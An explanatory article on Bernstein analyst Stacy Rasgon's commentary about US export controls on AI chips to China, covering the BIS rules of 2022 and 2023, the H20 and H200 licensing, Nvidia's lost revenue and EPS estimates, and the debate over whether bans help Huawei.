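# Stacy Rasgon on US chip export controls and Nvidia's business in China

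## Who Stacy Rasgon is and how the US limited AI chip sales to China

Stacy Rasgon is a stock analyst who covers American semiconductor companies for Bernstein, a firm that sells research to investors. The largest of those companies, Nvidia, designs most of the world's AI chips, the processors that developers use to train and run AI models. Since 2022 the US government has restricted which AI chips Nvidia and its rivals may sell to China, and reporters have often quoted Rasgon on the results. His comments bear on disputes over how much the limits cost Nvidia, whether barring a chip called the H20 helps Nvidia's Chinese competitor Huawei, and whether the government should take a share of sales in return for permission to export.

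According to *Stacy A. Rasgon, Bernstein Research*, a biography from SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, Rasgon earned a doctorate in chemical engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked at an IBM research centre, where he studied how plasma etching roughens the edges of semiconductor devices. He then advised chip companies as a consultant at McKinsey and joined Bernstein in April 2008. Institutional Investor's *The 2015 All-America Research Team* (2015) ranked him first among analysts in his field, and The Wall Street Transcript's *Semiconductor Equipment Positioned for Extended AI Investment Cycle* (2026) lists him in the same post in May 2026.

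Analysts write notes to help clients decide whether to own a share. A note usually contains a forecast of the company's revenue and profit, a target price and a rating such as "buy". When a government changes a rule, the analyst works out which products it covers, how much money they bring in and where the customers will go instead, and then adjusts the forecast. The forecast doesn't include the rule's effect on the Chinese army, which an analyst has no special means of estimating. Expertise in chip companies therefore supports the claim that a rule hurts Nvidia much better than the claim that the rule is a mistake. Rasgon also rated Nvidia a buy in July 2025, so looser limits would have helped a recommendation he had already made. That doesn't make his arguments wrong, but it is a reason to check them against other evidence. Several people often sign a Bernstein note, and when the press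 then quotes "Bernstein analysts", the words may not be Rasgon's.

### The 2022 rules and the chips Nvidia built to fit them

An export control is a government rule that bans selling certain goods abroad or requires permission to do so. For AI chips, that permission is an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department.

The limits on Nvidia began in August 2022, when BIS sent the company a letter requiring licences to ship the A100 and H100 data-centre chips to China and Russia. The A100 was already on sale, and the more powerful H100 was about to be. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, which the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) describes as rare. According to the company's filing, quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, the requirement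 also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly equalled the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. The government said it was worried about military use. Nvidia estimated that as much as $400 million of sales were at risk, according to McGregor (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the letter with a rule for the whole industry. Under *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both of two tests.

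The computing-power test multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Multiplying by the bit length puts chips that work at different levels of precision on one scale. The limit was 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The link-speed test measures how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and its limit was 600 gigabytes a second. BIS evidently set both limits with the A100 in mind, since that chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 4,992, and its link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

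Link speed matters because developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips at once. The chips must constantly swap partial results, so a slow connection leaves expensive processors idle. A games console also contains a powerful processor, but nobody needs to wire ten thousand consoles together. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, says the government used the double test to target only chips with very fast links, hoping to reach the data centres that train large models and leave consumer electronics alone.

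The rule applied to every buyer in China, civilian or military. BIS justified this by saying that China used advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens, and that Chinese policy deliberately blurred the line between commercial and military technology. Military buyers had also evaded an earlier restriction. According to CSIS, after the United States stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres in 2015, the centres kept obtaining them through shell companies. BIS also announced that it would presume against granting most licences, so the licence requirement was in practice a ban.

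The export controls covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could legally avoid them by making chips that failed one. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, records that Nvidia made versions of the A100 and H100 for China, named the A800 and H800, with the link cut to 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 kept the A100's full score of 4,992 for computing power, and Nvidia could sell it without a licence. The chips were still useful despite the slower link. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

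### Why BIS changed the test in 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reached a similar view of the modified chips. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published that October, reported that some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the chips those limits covered. BIS therefore dropped link speed as a test. A chip with enough computing power would now need a licence however slowly it exchanged data with other chips, and this change alone was enough to bar the A800 and H800.

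Dropping the link test left another way round. A customer who cannot buy one big chip can buy several small ones, each below the limit, and connect them. To deal with this BIS added a second measure, which its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, describes as a way to "preempt future workarounds". The two measures in the 2023 rule are these:

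- *Total processing performance* is close to the old computing-power score: operations per second, in trillions, times bit length, taking whichever precision gives the highest result.
- *Performance density* is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on technology and security, explains that the area excludes separate memory stacks, and that density serves as a rough indicator of how advanced a chip is, because newer designs fit more computing into the same space.

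A data-centre chip needs a full licence if its total performance is at least 4,800, or if its total performance is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92.

The density rule can cover a powerful chip even if it is split into smaller ones. The A100 has a total performance of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. If Nvidia had divided the design into three equal chips, each would have had a total performance of only 1,664, far below 4,800, and a Chinese buyer could have made up the difference by ordering three times as many. But each chip would also have had a third of the area, so its density would still have been about 6.0 and it would have needed a licence.

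A lower tier covers data-centre chips just short of these limits. These chips have either total performance from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or total performance of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. An exporter must notify BIS before shipping such a chip to China, and BIS then has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

The 2023 rule also contains BIS's replies to public comments. Some commenters argued that American firms reinvest their Chinese revenue in research, which keeps them ahead of Chinese competitors. BIS accepted that trade with China mattered but said such concerns could not stop it from acting on national security. Another commenter pointed out that Chinese military systems mostly use older chips made in China. BIS agreed that this was true of certain weapons but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons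 design depend on advanced chips. An analyst like Rasgon can help resolve the dispute over revenue with figures, but the dispute over weapons depends largely on intelligence that he and most of BIS's other critics cannot see.

### How the H20 passed, and why it came to need a licence anyway

Nvidia announced the H20 for the Chinese market in November 2023. It is a modified H100 with fewer working processor cores, and its figures fall just within the new rule's limits. The H20 performs about 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying 296 by 8 gives 2,368. Dividing that by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres, the same as the H100's, gives a density of about 2.9.

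With those two numbers, the H20 falls outside both the licence and notification tiers. Its total performance of 2,368 is less than half the 4,800 licence threshold. Performance above 1,600 also triggers a licence if density is at least 5.92, but the H20's density is only 2.9. The chip comes closer to the notification tier, falling 32 points short of the 2,400 performance threshold and slightly short of the 3.2 density threshold. Disabling cores lowered both measures because it cut computing power without changing the chip's area, and density is performance divided by area.

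Listed speeds and silicon areas give the following results for the five chips.

| Chip | Total performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | Licence |
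| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free (released later) | Free |

By this measure the H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing power, a much deeper cut than Nvidia had made for the H800. But its link is as fast as the H100's, as the link-speed column shows, because BIS stopped testing link speed in 2023 and Nvidia no longer had a reason to reduce it. BIS did not test memory speed either, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the original H100. Memory speed matters most for inference, the work of running a model after training. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new piece of text, so memory speed often limits how fast it can produce text, leaving some computing power unused. The Congressional Research Service describes the H20 as a chip optimised for inference.

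Nvidia could export the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025. On 9 April the government told the company that it would need one, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. According to an Nvidia filing, the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The 2023 test had left out both kinds of bandwidth. The only official reason given in the filing was the risk that buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. Nvidia (2025) reported the following month that the requirement had left it with unwanted stock and a $4.5 billion charge.

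The reference to supercomputers relates to a separate control. Since 2022, exporters have needed a licence for many products, including chips that otherwise require none, when they know the products will go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer by its computing capacity within a given space, and one of the qualifying levels is 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion operations a second) at 32-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a modest hall. An H20 performs about 44 trillion such operations a second, so roughly 4,500 of them in that space would reach this level, and AI companies routinely build clusters of that size.

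An outside group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* alleged that this had already happened. It said the Chinese internet company Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely" in breach of the supercomputer control, and that the machine DeepSeek used to train its V3 model was probably in breach as well. These were the group's inferences. According to Nvidia, the government cited only a risk and named no offender.

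The licence requirement stayed in force, but the government became willing to grant licences after about three months. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 the Trump administration signalled, as part of a trade truce with China, that it might allow H20 sales. In August BIS licensed the H20 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD for sale in China, on terms that would give the US government 15% of the proceeds.

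## What lost China sales cost Nvidia

Nvidia's shares fell 6.6% in after-hours trading when the company disclosed the August 2022 licence requirement. In a Reuters story carried by TechCentral, Rasgon called the likely hit to sales "manageable" and said it did not change the case for investing in the company, "but it's not a good look". He inferred from the disclosure that about 10% of Nvidia's data-centre sales came from China. He thought the open question was what the two sides would do next.

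His 10% can be reproduced by dividing the sales Nvidia had at risk by its data-centre revenue in the preceding quarter. The sales at risk were $400 million, already booked for the quarter then under way. *NVIDIA Announces Preliminary Financial Results for Second Quarter Fiscal 2023*, a company announcement reproduced by btarunr (2022), puts the data-centre revenue at $3.81 billion, which gives 10.5%. The $400 million was about 7% of the $5.9 billion that Nvidia expected to sell across all its businesses in the quarter under way. Nvidia stood to lose the full $400 million only if Chinese customers refused to buy a weaker Nvidia chip instead.

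But this calculation leaves out whatever Chinese data centres bought from Nvidia that didn't need a licence. A year later, the Morningstar analyst Colello (2023) noted in *Nvidia* that the company put China at 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. The share in 2022 wasn't necessarily twice Rasgon's figure, because by 2023 the AI boom had begun and Chinese internet companies had reportedly ordered up to $5 billion of A800s and H800s, possibly to stock up before the next restriction. Still, the 10% was a poor guide to what Nvidia could lose if the government restricted more chips, as it later did.

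### Why the 2023 rule did little immediate damage

When the government barred Nvidia's A800 and H800 in October 2023, Cherney and Nellis of Reuters cited Rasgon's analysis that the new rule might also cover AMD's MI250. If it did, AMD had few Chinese sales of that chip left to lose, because it had already said in September 2022 that licence requirements would stop MI250 exports to China.

Nvidia had more at stake, but its redesigned chips had kept Chinese customers buying for a year after the first restriction, and by late 2023 demand for its chips exceeded supply. Colello wrote that Nvidia was selling every chip its manufacturer, TSMC, could produce, and that the main bottleneck was advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Nvidia could therefore give the capacity it had reserved for China to other customers and lose much less than the full value of the Chinese orders.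 Colello concluded that even an immediate end to China sales would not materially harm near-term results.

Nvidia's own figures mostly support this. *Nvidia warns that sales to destinations like China* (King, 2023) reports that data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2023 was $14.5 billion, up 279% from a year earlier. China and the other destinations under the new limits had supplied about a quarter of data-centre revenue. Nvidia expected sales there to fall sharply, but expected growth elsewhere to more than make up for it. That growth hid part of the loss, though. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter would have been higher without the new limits.

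By early 2024 China's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales had dropped to a low or middle single-digit percentage, according to a report cited by TrendForce, a market research firm. Nvidia then won back some of the business with its H20 chip. In the quarter to April 2025 it sold $4.6 billion of H20s, about 12% of its data-centre revenue, before the new licence requirement stopped shipments.

### Three sums from the H20 restriction

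Nvidia had designed the H20 mainly for China, so it could not simply redirect its stock as it had redirected factory capacity in 2023. Press coverage of the damage often mixes up three figures:

- $5.5 billion is the charge that Nvidia forecast on 15 April 2025. It covered H20 stock, commitments to buy parts, and related reserves, as Constellation Research explained in *Nvidia to eat $5.5 billion in H20 inventory*.
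- $4.5 billion is the charge that Nvidia actually took for the quarter ending 27 April. In its *Form 10-Q* (2025), the quarterly report that US companies file with regulators, Nvidia explained that the charge came in lower because it could re-use certain materials.
- $8.0 billion is the H20 revenue that Nvidia expected to lose in the next quarter, May to July.

The first two figures are the forecast and actual size of the same write-down, a charge against profit for stock or purchase commitments that have lost their value. The third is lost revenue. *NVIDIA, AMD to Hand Over 15% of China AI Revenue* (Jackson, 2025) wrongly describes the $5.5 billion as lost sales. Nvidia also lost sales in the April quarter, when it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s. That brings the lost revenue over the two quarters to about $10.5 billion.

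Adding the write-down to that total would count the cost of making the chips twice. Suppose a chip costs $30 to make and sells for $100. If the sale falls through, the maker loses $70 of profit, and if nobody else wants the chip, it also loses the $30 it spent making it. The whole loss is $100, the same as the lost revenue, so the lost revenue already includes the $30 write-down.

The write-down alone cut Nvidia's earnings per share (EPS), its profit divided by its number of shares, from $0.96 to $0.81 for the April quarter, by Nvidia's own adjusted measure. For the next quarter, Nvidia forecast revenue of $45 billion after subtracting the $8 billion in lost sales, so the restriction reduced its expected revenue by about 15%. Actual revenue was $46.7 billion, 56% more than a year earlier.

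### How much of Nvidia's revenue came from China

Analysts had expected a somewhat smaller loss. Fortune (2025) reported in April that analysts at Wedbush, an investment firm, estimated that China supplied just over 10% of Nvidia's revenue and expected future revenue to fall by about 10%. According to Jackson, Rasgon gave a higher figure for China's share, expecting it to be approximately 13% "by the end of 2025", even before the April licence requirement.

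The date is odd, since an estimate for the end of 2025 would have to allow for a restriction imposed that April. The 13% most likely refers to Nvidia's fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025. Either way, it fits the company's filings well. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia billed $5.52 billion to customers in China, including Hong Kong, which was 12.5% of its total revenue of $44.06 billion. If Nvidia had also shipped the $2.5 billion of blocked H20s and billed them all to China, the share would have been about 17%. So 13% was a fair estimate of China's recent share of sales but probably too low for where that share was heading.

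Published figures for China's share differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Period | China's share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Aug–Oct 2022 | about 10% | Booked sales of the A100 and H100, against the previous quarter's data-centre revenue |
| 2023, before the October rule | 20–25% | Data-centre revenue |
| Early 2024 | low to mid single digits | Data-centre revenue |
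| Feb–Apr 2024 | 9.6% | All revenue, by where Nvidia sent the bill |
| Feb–Apr 2025 | 12.5% | All revenue, by where Nvidia sent the bill |
| May–Jul 2025 | 6.0% | All revenue, by where Nvidia sent the bill |
| Fiscal 2026 (to January 2026) | 9.1% | All revenue, by where the direct customer has its headquarters |

The last row does not show a recovery, because Nvidia changed how it assigns revenue to countries during the year, as TheEnergyMag reported in *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The new method counts a Chinese company's direct purchases as China revenue even when Nvidia ships the goods to another country. The earlier method, based on billing location, was also flawed, since the company that pays the bill may not be the one that uses the chips.

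### Rasgon's estimate of what a reopening was worth

In July 2025 Nvidia announced that it expected to resume H20 sales. Rasgon called this a "welcome surprise" in a note summarised by TipRanks, a website that tracks analysts. Nvidia had said it was applying for licences and that the government had assured it they would be granted. Rasgon warned that, given the administration's history, this was not necessarily the same as having the licences, although it seemed "close enough". He expected few shipments in the two weeks left of the quarter and thought it unclear whether every customer who had accounted for the lost $8 billion in sales would get a licence.

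He also estimated that every $10 billion or so of recovered China revenue would add roughly $0.25 to EPS. TipRanks attributes this estimate to Rasgon by name, while Saleem quotes the same sentence in *Bernstein Analyst Declares NVIDIA H20 Ban Was "Unnecessary And, Frankly, Somewhat Nonsensical"* and credits it to Bernstein.

Nvidia's May 2025 results contain everything needed to check it. The company expected a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods) of 72% and a tax rate of 16.5%, and it had 24.6 billion shares, counting those it was likely to issue to employees. The calculation is:

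extra EPS = revenue × gross margin × (1 − tax rate) ÷ number of shares

= $10 billion × 0.72 × 0.835 ÷ 24.6 billion = about $0.24

That is very close to Rasgon's figure. The calculation assumes that Nvidia's other costs, such as research and salaries, would not rise with the extra sales, which seems reasonable for a chip it had already designed. The assumption that the H20 earned the company's average margin is less certain. At a 60% margin, $10 billion would add only about $0.20. But Nvidia had already charged the cost of its leftover H20s against profit, so selling those would bring in revenue at almost no further cost. If the whole $10 billion came in at no further cost, the gain would be $0.34. Rasgon allowed for this separately when he wrote that Nvidia might reverse part of the $4.5 billion charge.

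He then estimated that Nvidia would earn an extra $0.40–0.50 a share if it recovered $15–20 billion over the rest of its fiscal year. The formula gives $0.37–0.49. Nvidia's adjusted earnings that year were $4.77 a share, so the recovery would have raised profit by roughly 8–10%.

The arithmetic is sound, but Rasgon's $15–20 billion range was optimistic. Only two full quarters remained in the fiscal year, which would have brought in $16 billion at the $8 billion a quarter Nvidia had expected before the restriction. To reach his range, nearly all of Nvidia's old customers would have had to get licences and resume buying at the old pace almost immediately, and Rasgon had just questioned whether they would all get licences.

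### What Nvidia sold after the reopening

Very little of that revenue arrived. Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter to July 2025, although it sold some of its stock elsewhere. A few Chinese customers had licences by late August (Fortune, 2025). Kress said that H20 revenue could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased, according to *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025). The actual figure was about $50 million, according to *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4* (TrendForce). By Rasgon's rule of thumb, that adds about a tenth of a cent to EPS. Nvidia told investors to expect no change in the following quarter (Fortune, November 2025).

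Rasgon had presented the $15–20 billion as a possibility, so this doesn't make him wrong about the value of each sale. His caution was justified, but it concerned only one of the obstacles, whether Washington would issue the licences. Washington issued some, but the orders didn't follow, at a time when Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying.

The same thing happened with the H200, the stronger chip that President Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow into China. On Nvidia's earnings call for the quarter to April 2026, Kress said that the government had approved licences but that Nvidia had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in, according to CEOInterviews' *Colette Kress on China export controls*. Some H200s were later shipped, and on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held that August, Kress said they made up less than 1%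 of the quarter's data-centre revenue. That revenue was $89 billion, so Nvidia sold China less than $890 million of H200s. Their margin was also below the company's average, so the rule of thumb would overstate their value.

Meanwhile Nvidia's total revenue kept growing, reaching $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, more than double the year-earlier figure, and the company forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no AI chip sales to Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Rasgon's description of the impact as "manageable" has remained accurate under restrictions far broader than the one he was discussing.

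Supply shortages make the loss smaller still. Kress said in August 2026 that customers' plans implied Nvidia's sales would double in the next fiscal year, but that the company expected growth of only about 70% because it could not get enough supply. If an H200 for China uses scarce parts that could have gone into a chip for someone else, much of its revenue replaces revenue Nvidia would have earned anyway. Rasgon's rule of thumb counts all recovered China revenue as extra. That was reasonable in July 2025, when Nvidia held H20s that few other customers wanted, but it is much less reasonable now.

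Nvidia may still be losing a lot of money in China, even though the company is growing very fast. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said in August 2025 that China could be worth $50 billion to Nvidia that year if it could offer competitive products. By Rasgon's rule of thumb, that is about $1.25 a share in earnings, or a quarter of what Nvidia earned in fiscal 2026. Huang was campaigning for looser controls, and his figure depends on selling chips much better than the H20, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

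Some of that money may have reached Nvidia anyway. *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. On the August call, Kress put Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt at roughly $18 billion for the H100's generation and $25 billion for the next. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would mean roughly $27–38 billion of sales, which Nvidia would have recorded under other countries. If the estimate is even roughly right, Nvidia's reported China revenue understates Chinese demand for its chips, and the controls have cost the company less than its accounts suggest.

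## Whether banning the H20 hands China's market to Huawei

Bernstein responded to the H20 licence requirement of April 2025 by telling clients in a note that a ban "would make no sense". It argued that the chip already performed well below Chinese alternatives and that blocking it "would simply hand the Chinese AI market completely over to Huawei". Benzinga's *Nvidia Chip Ban Won't Stop China's AI Momentum, Say Analysts* credits these words to "Bernstein analysts" and doesn't name Rasgon. He made much the same case under his own name in July 2025, when Nvidia expected to resume sales. According to TipRanks, he had always considered the ban unnecessary and "somewhat nonsensical".

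Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. The H20 is weaker than AI chips that Chinese companies can already buy at home.
2. Companies that cannot get the H20 will turn to Huawei.
3. Those sales will speed up the development of Chinese chips, some of which may eventually sell outside China.
4. If Nvidia can compete in China, even with a limited chip, it keeps the advantage of its software ecosystem, meaning the tools, code and trained developers tied to its products.

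The claim that the H20 is inferior is in some tension with the claim that a ban would drive buyers to Huawei. If Huawei's chips were plainly better and easy to get, buyers would have switched without a ban. Yet ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had about 1.3 million H20s on order, worth more than $16 billion, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wanted the government to stop the shipments. Those companies saw advantages in the H20 that Bernstein's comparison missed, and they also couldn't get enough chips from Huawei.

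### How the H20 compares with Huawei's chips

Huawei sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. The main ones in 2025 were the 910B and the 910C, which joins two 910B processors in one package. Huawei discloses little about them, so the Ascend figures below are approximate.

| Chip | Computing power (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Link speed (GB/s) |
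|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 900 |
| Ascend 910B | about 320 | about 1.6 | about 390 |
| Ascend 910C | about 780 | about 3.2 | about 780 |

Bernstein was right about computing power. The H20 has less than half as much as Huawei's 910B and about a fifth as much as Huawei's 910C. But it has faster memory and chip-to-chip links than either.

Which of these matters more depends on the job. Running a model depends heavily on memory speed, because the chip rereads the parameters for each new token (a word or part of a word). A model with 20 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each fills 40 gigabytes, which an H20 can read 100 times a second, a 910C 80 times and a 910B 40 times. For each token, the H20 spends 10 milliseconds reading the parameters and about 0.3 milliseconds doing the arithmetic. With a single user, its processor is therefore idle about 97% of the time, and more computing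 power would barely help.

Companies that serve the public, though, group users together, so that a single pass through the parameters produces the next token for everyone in the group. Each added user requires more arithmetic but no more reading of parameters. By the listed figures, the H20 reaches the limit of its computing power at about 37 simultaneous users, and the 910C overtakes it at about 46. In practice the 910C overtakes it later, and may never do so when conversations are long, because the chips also have to read each user's conversation from memory.

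In training, by contrast, the chip processes thousands of tokens for each pass through the parameters, so computing power limits the speed and the H20 is a poor choice.

IFP's estimates favour the H20 more strongly than the specifications do. IFP reports that the H20 runs models 20% faster than the H100, which is close to the ratio of their memory speeds, and that the 910C reportedly reaches only about 60% of the H100's performance when running models. That would make the 910C half as fast as the H20. According to a Reuters report cited by Benzinga, however, the 910C matches the H100. The gap between these estimates probably reflects differences in workloads and software as much as the chips themselves. Still, "well below Chinese alternatives" describes the H20 as a training chip, and Nvidia's customers were buying it mainly to run models.

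IFP adds that running models has become part of developing them. Developers use existing models to write training data for new ones, and reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many attempts at a problem. Newer models also produce long chains of reasoning before they answer. A chip that is slow at conventional training can therefore still help a company build a better model.

### How many chips Huawei could make

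Bernstein asked companies and found that "most companies are able to carry on without H20 chips", partly by combining Huawei chips with Nvidia ones. Carrying on requires less than replacing 1.3 million chips, however. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while SemiAnalysis put the figure at around 800,000.

Much of Huawei's output also depended on foreign parts. According to IFP, Huawei had obtained more than two million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of US export controls. It had also stockpiled more than a year's worth of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, before the US restricted it in December 2024. Chinese companies could not yet make either at scale. Two million dies are enough for about a million 910Cs,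 or about 750,000 if roughly a quarter of the chips fail during packaging, as CSIS heard.

Benzinga cites a Financial Times report that the yield of Huawei's Chinese-made Ascend chips, the share that work, had risen from about 20% to 40% in a year. The increase made Ascend production profitable for the first time, according to the report, and Huawei was aiming for 60%.

Based on listed speeds, the 1.3 million H20s in the blocked order have about a quarter of the total computing power of the million 910Cs Huawei could build from its stockpiled dies, but about 60% more total memory bandwidth. That extra bandwidth made the H20 order more useful for running models than all of those 910Cs.

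IFP and CSIS's main argument for restricting the H20 is that if Huawei already sells every chip it can produce, a ban wouldn't increase its sales, at least not soon. Chinese buyers would end up with fewer chips. IFP quotes the chief executive of DeepSeek, who said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

US regulations contain a test for objections like Bernstein's. A control counts as ineffective if a comparable product is available from a non-US source "in sufficient quantities". IFP concluded that Huawei's 910C was not available in large enough numbers, whatever its quality, and the 2025 figures seem to support that. The weakest part of Bernstein's claim was that a ban would hand the market "completely" to Huawei.

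The shortage has continued. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. A year later, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026), Huawei announced that the training version of a newer chip, the Ascend 960, would arrive three quarters early, but admitted that supply could not keep up. Huawei therefore has few chips to spare for export, so Rasgon's worry about Chinese chips spreading abroad is still mostly a prediction.

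### What the software ecosystem is worth

Rasgon's argument is stronger over a longer period, because a customer that leaves Nvidia may not come back. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming software, and code written for it doesn't run on Huawei's Ascend chips without extensive changes. Bernstein described one Chinese company that needed 200 engineers and six months to move to Huawei's chips, and ended up with 90% of its previous performance.

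A cost like that keeps customers with Nvidia for as long as they can buy its chips. But a company pays most of it only once. After it has rewritten its code and trained its staff, its next order from Huawei is much easier, and other Ascend users may benefit from the tools it built. A ban could therefore help Huawei even in a year when it has nothing extra to sell. Huawei is also trying to make switching easier. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei aims to make Ascend able to run every AI model.

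It is harder to judge how much the H20 itself helped keep Chinese developers on CUDA. By IFP's count, about a million H20s were already in China when the US government imposed the licence requirement, and they remained usable afterwards.

The ecosystem argument is also awkward as a basis for policy, because if selling the H20 keeps China dependent on Nvidia, Beijing has as good a reason to refuse the sales as Washington has to allow them. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, defended the July 2025 reopening by saying that the US wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

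### Beijing's response to the H20 and H200

Beijing largely refused the H20. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that sales to China would resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. Officials then urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work, and in September the regulator told the biggest internet firms to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. H20 sales fell to almost nothing even though Washington was now issuing licences.

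The H200 is a better test of Beijing's motives because nobody could dismiss it as inferior. It has more than six times the H20's computing power and, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), capabilities that Chinese alternatives have yet to match. Trump agreed to let the H200 into China, and the US government began considering licence applications case by case in January 2026, but by February Nvidia still hadn't sold any H200s there.

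By May the US had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Each could buy up to 100,000 H200s, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), which implies a US limit of about a million chips. AsiaOne cites a July report in The Information that Chinese approvals might total fewer than 200,000. Chinese officials intended those chips for training and wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for running models.

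That division of labour matters to Rasgon's argument because the H20 is good at running models, and by mid-2026 Beijing was trying to reserve that work for Chinese chips. The H20 would therefore probably have struggled to find buyers even without American restrictions.

Chinese buyers still wanted Nvidia's chips. By November about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export controls, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Beijing could still block these orders, as it blocked the earlier card. But they support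 Rasgon's view that Nvidia can keep Chinese customers even with a constrained chip, if both governments allow the sales.

Licensed sales picked up briefly. A Reuters story carried in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. Colette Kress, interim chief executive during Jensen Huang's short absence, announced on 17 November that the shipments had stopped. She gave no reason and did not say whether they would resume.

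### Why the effect of the US ban is hard to isolate

Huawei has gained ground, much as Bernstein predicted. Its chairman Eric Xu claimed in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Xu has an interest in the claim, and Nvidia's licensed sales had been so small that they were easy to exceed. Outside analysts also expect Huawei to gain, but alongside Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports that the two companies are set to dominate sales for AI servers, and analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect them to gain most.

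The H20 ban may not have caused Huawei's gains. The US refused licences for only about three months. For most of the time since, Washington has been willing to let Nvidia sell at least some AI chips, but Beijing has held down purchases. Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, has argued that Beijing wants self-reliance whatever Washington allows. On that view, Huawei would have gained the market anyway, limited mainly by how many chips it could make, and the ban changed the timing only slightly.

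Rasgon's side can reasonably reply that Beijing's policy is partly a response to Washington's. The US has barred the A100, then the A800 and then the H20, so China has good reason not to build an industry on the next permitted chip. Research from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, supports the related view that controls strengthen China's incentive to develop its own technology. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) also predict that American pressure could speed the move to domestic chips, though one would expect a state newspaper to carry that message.

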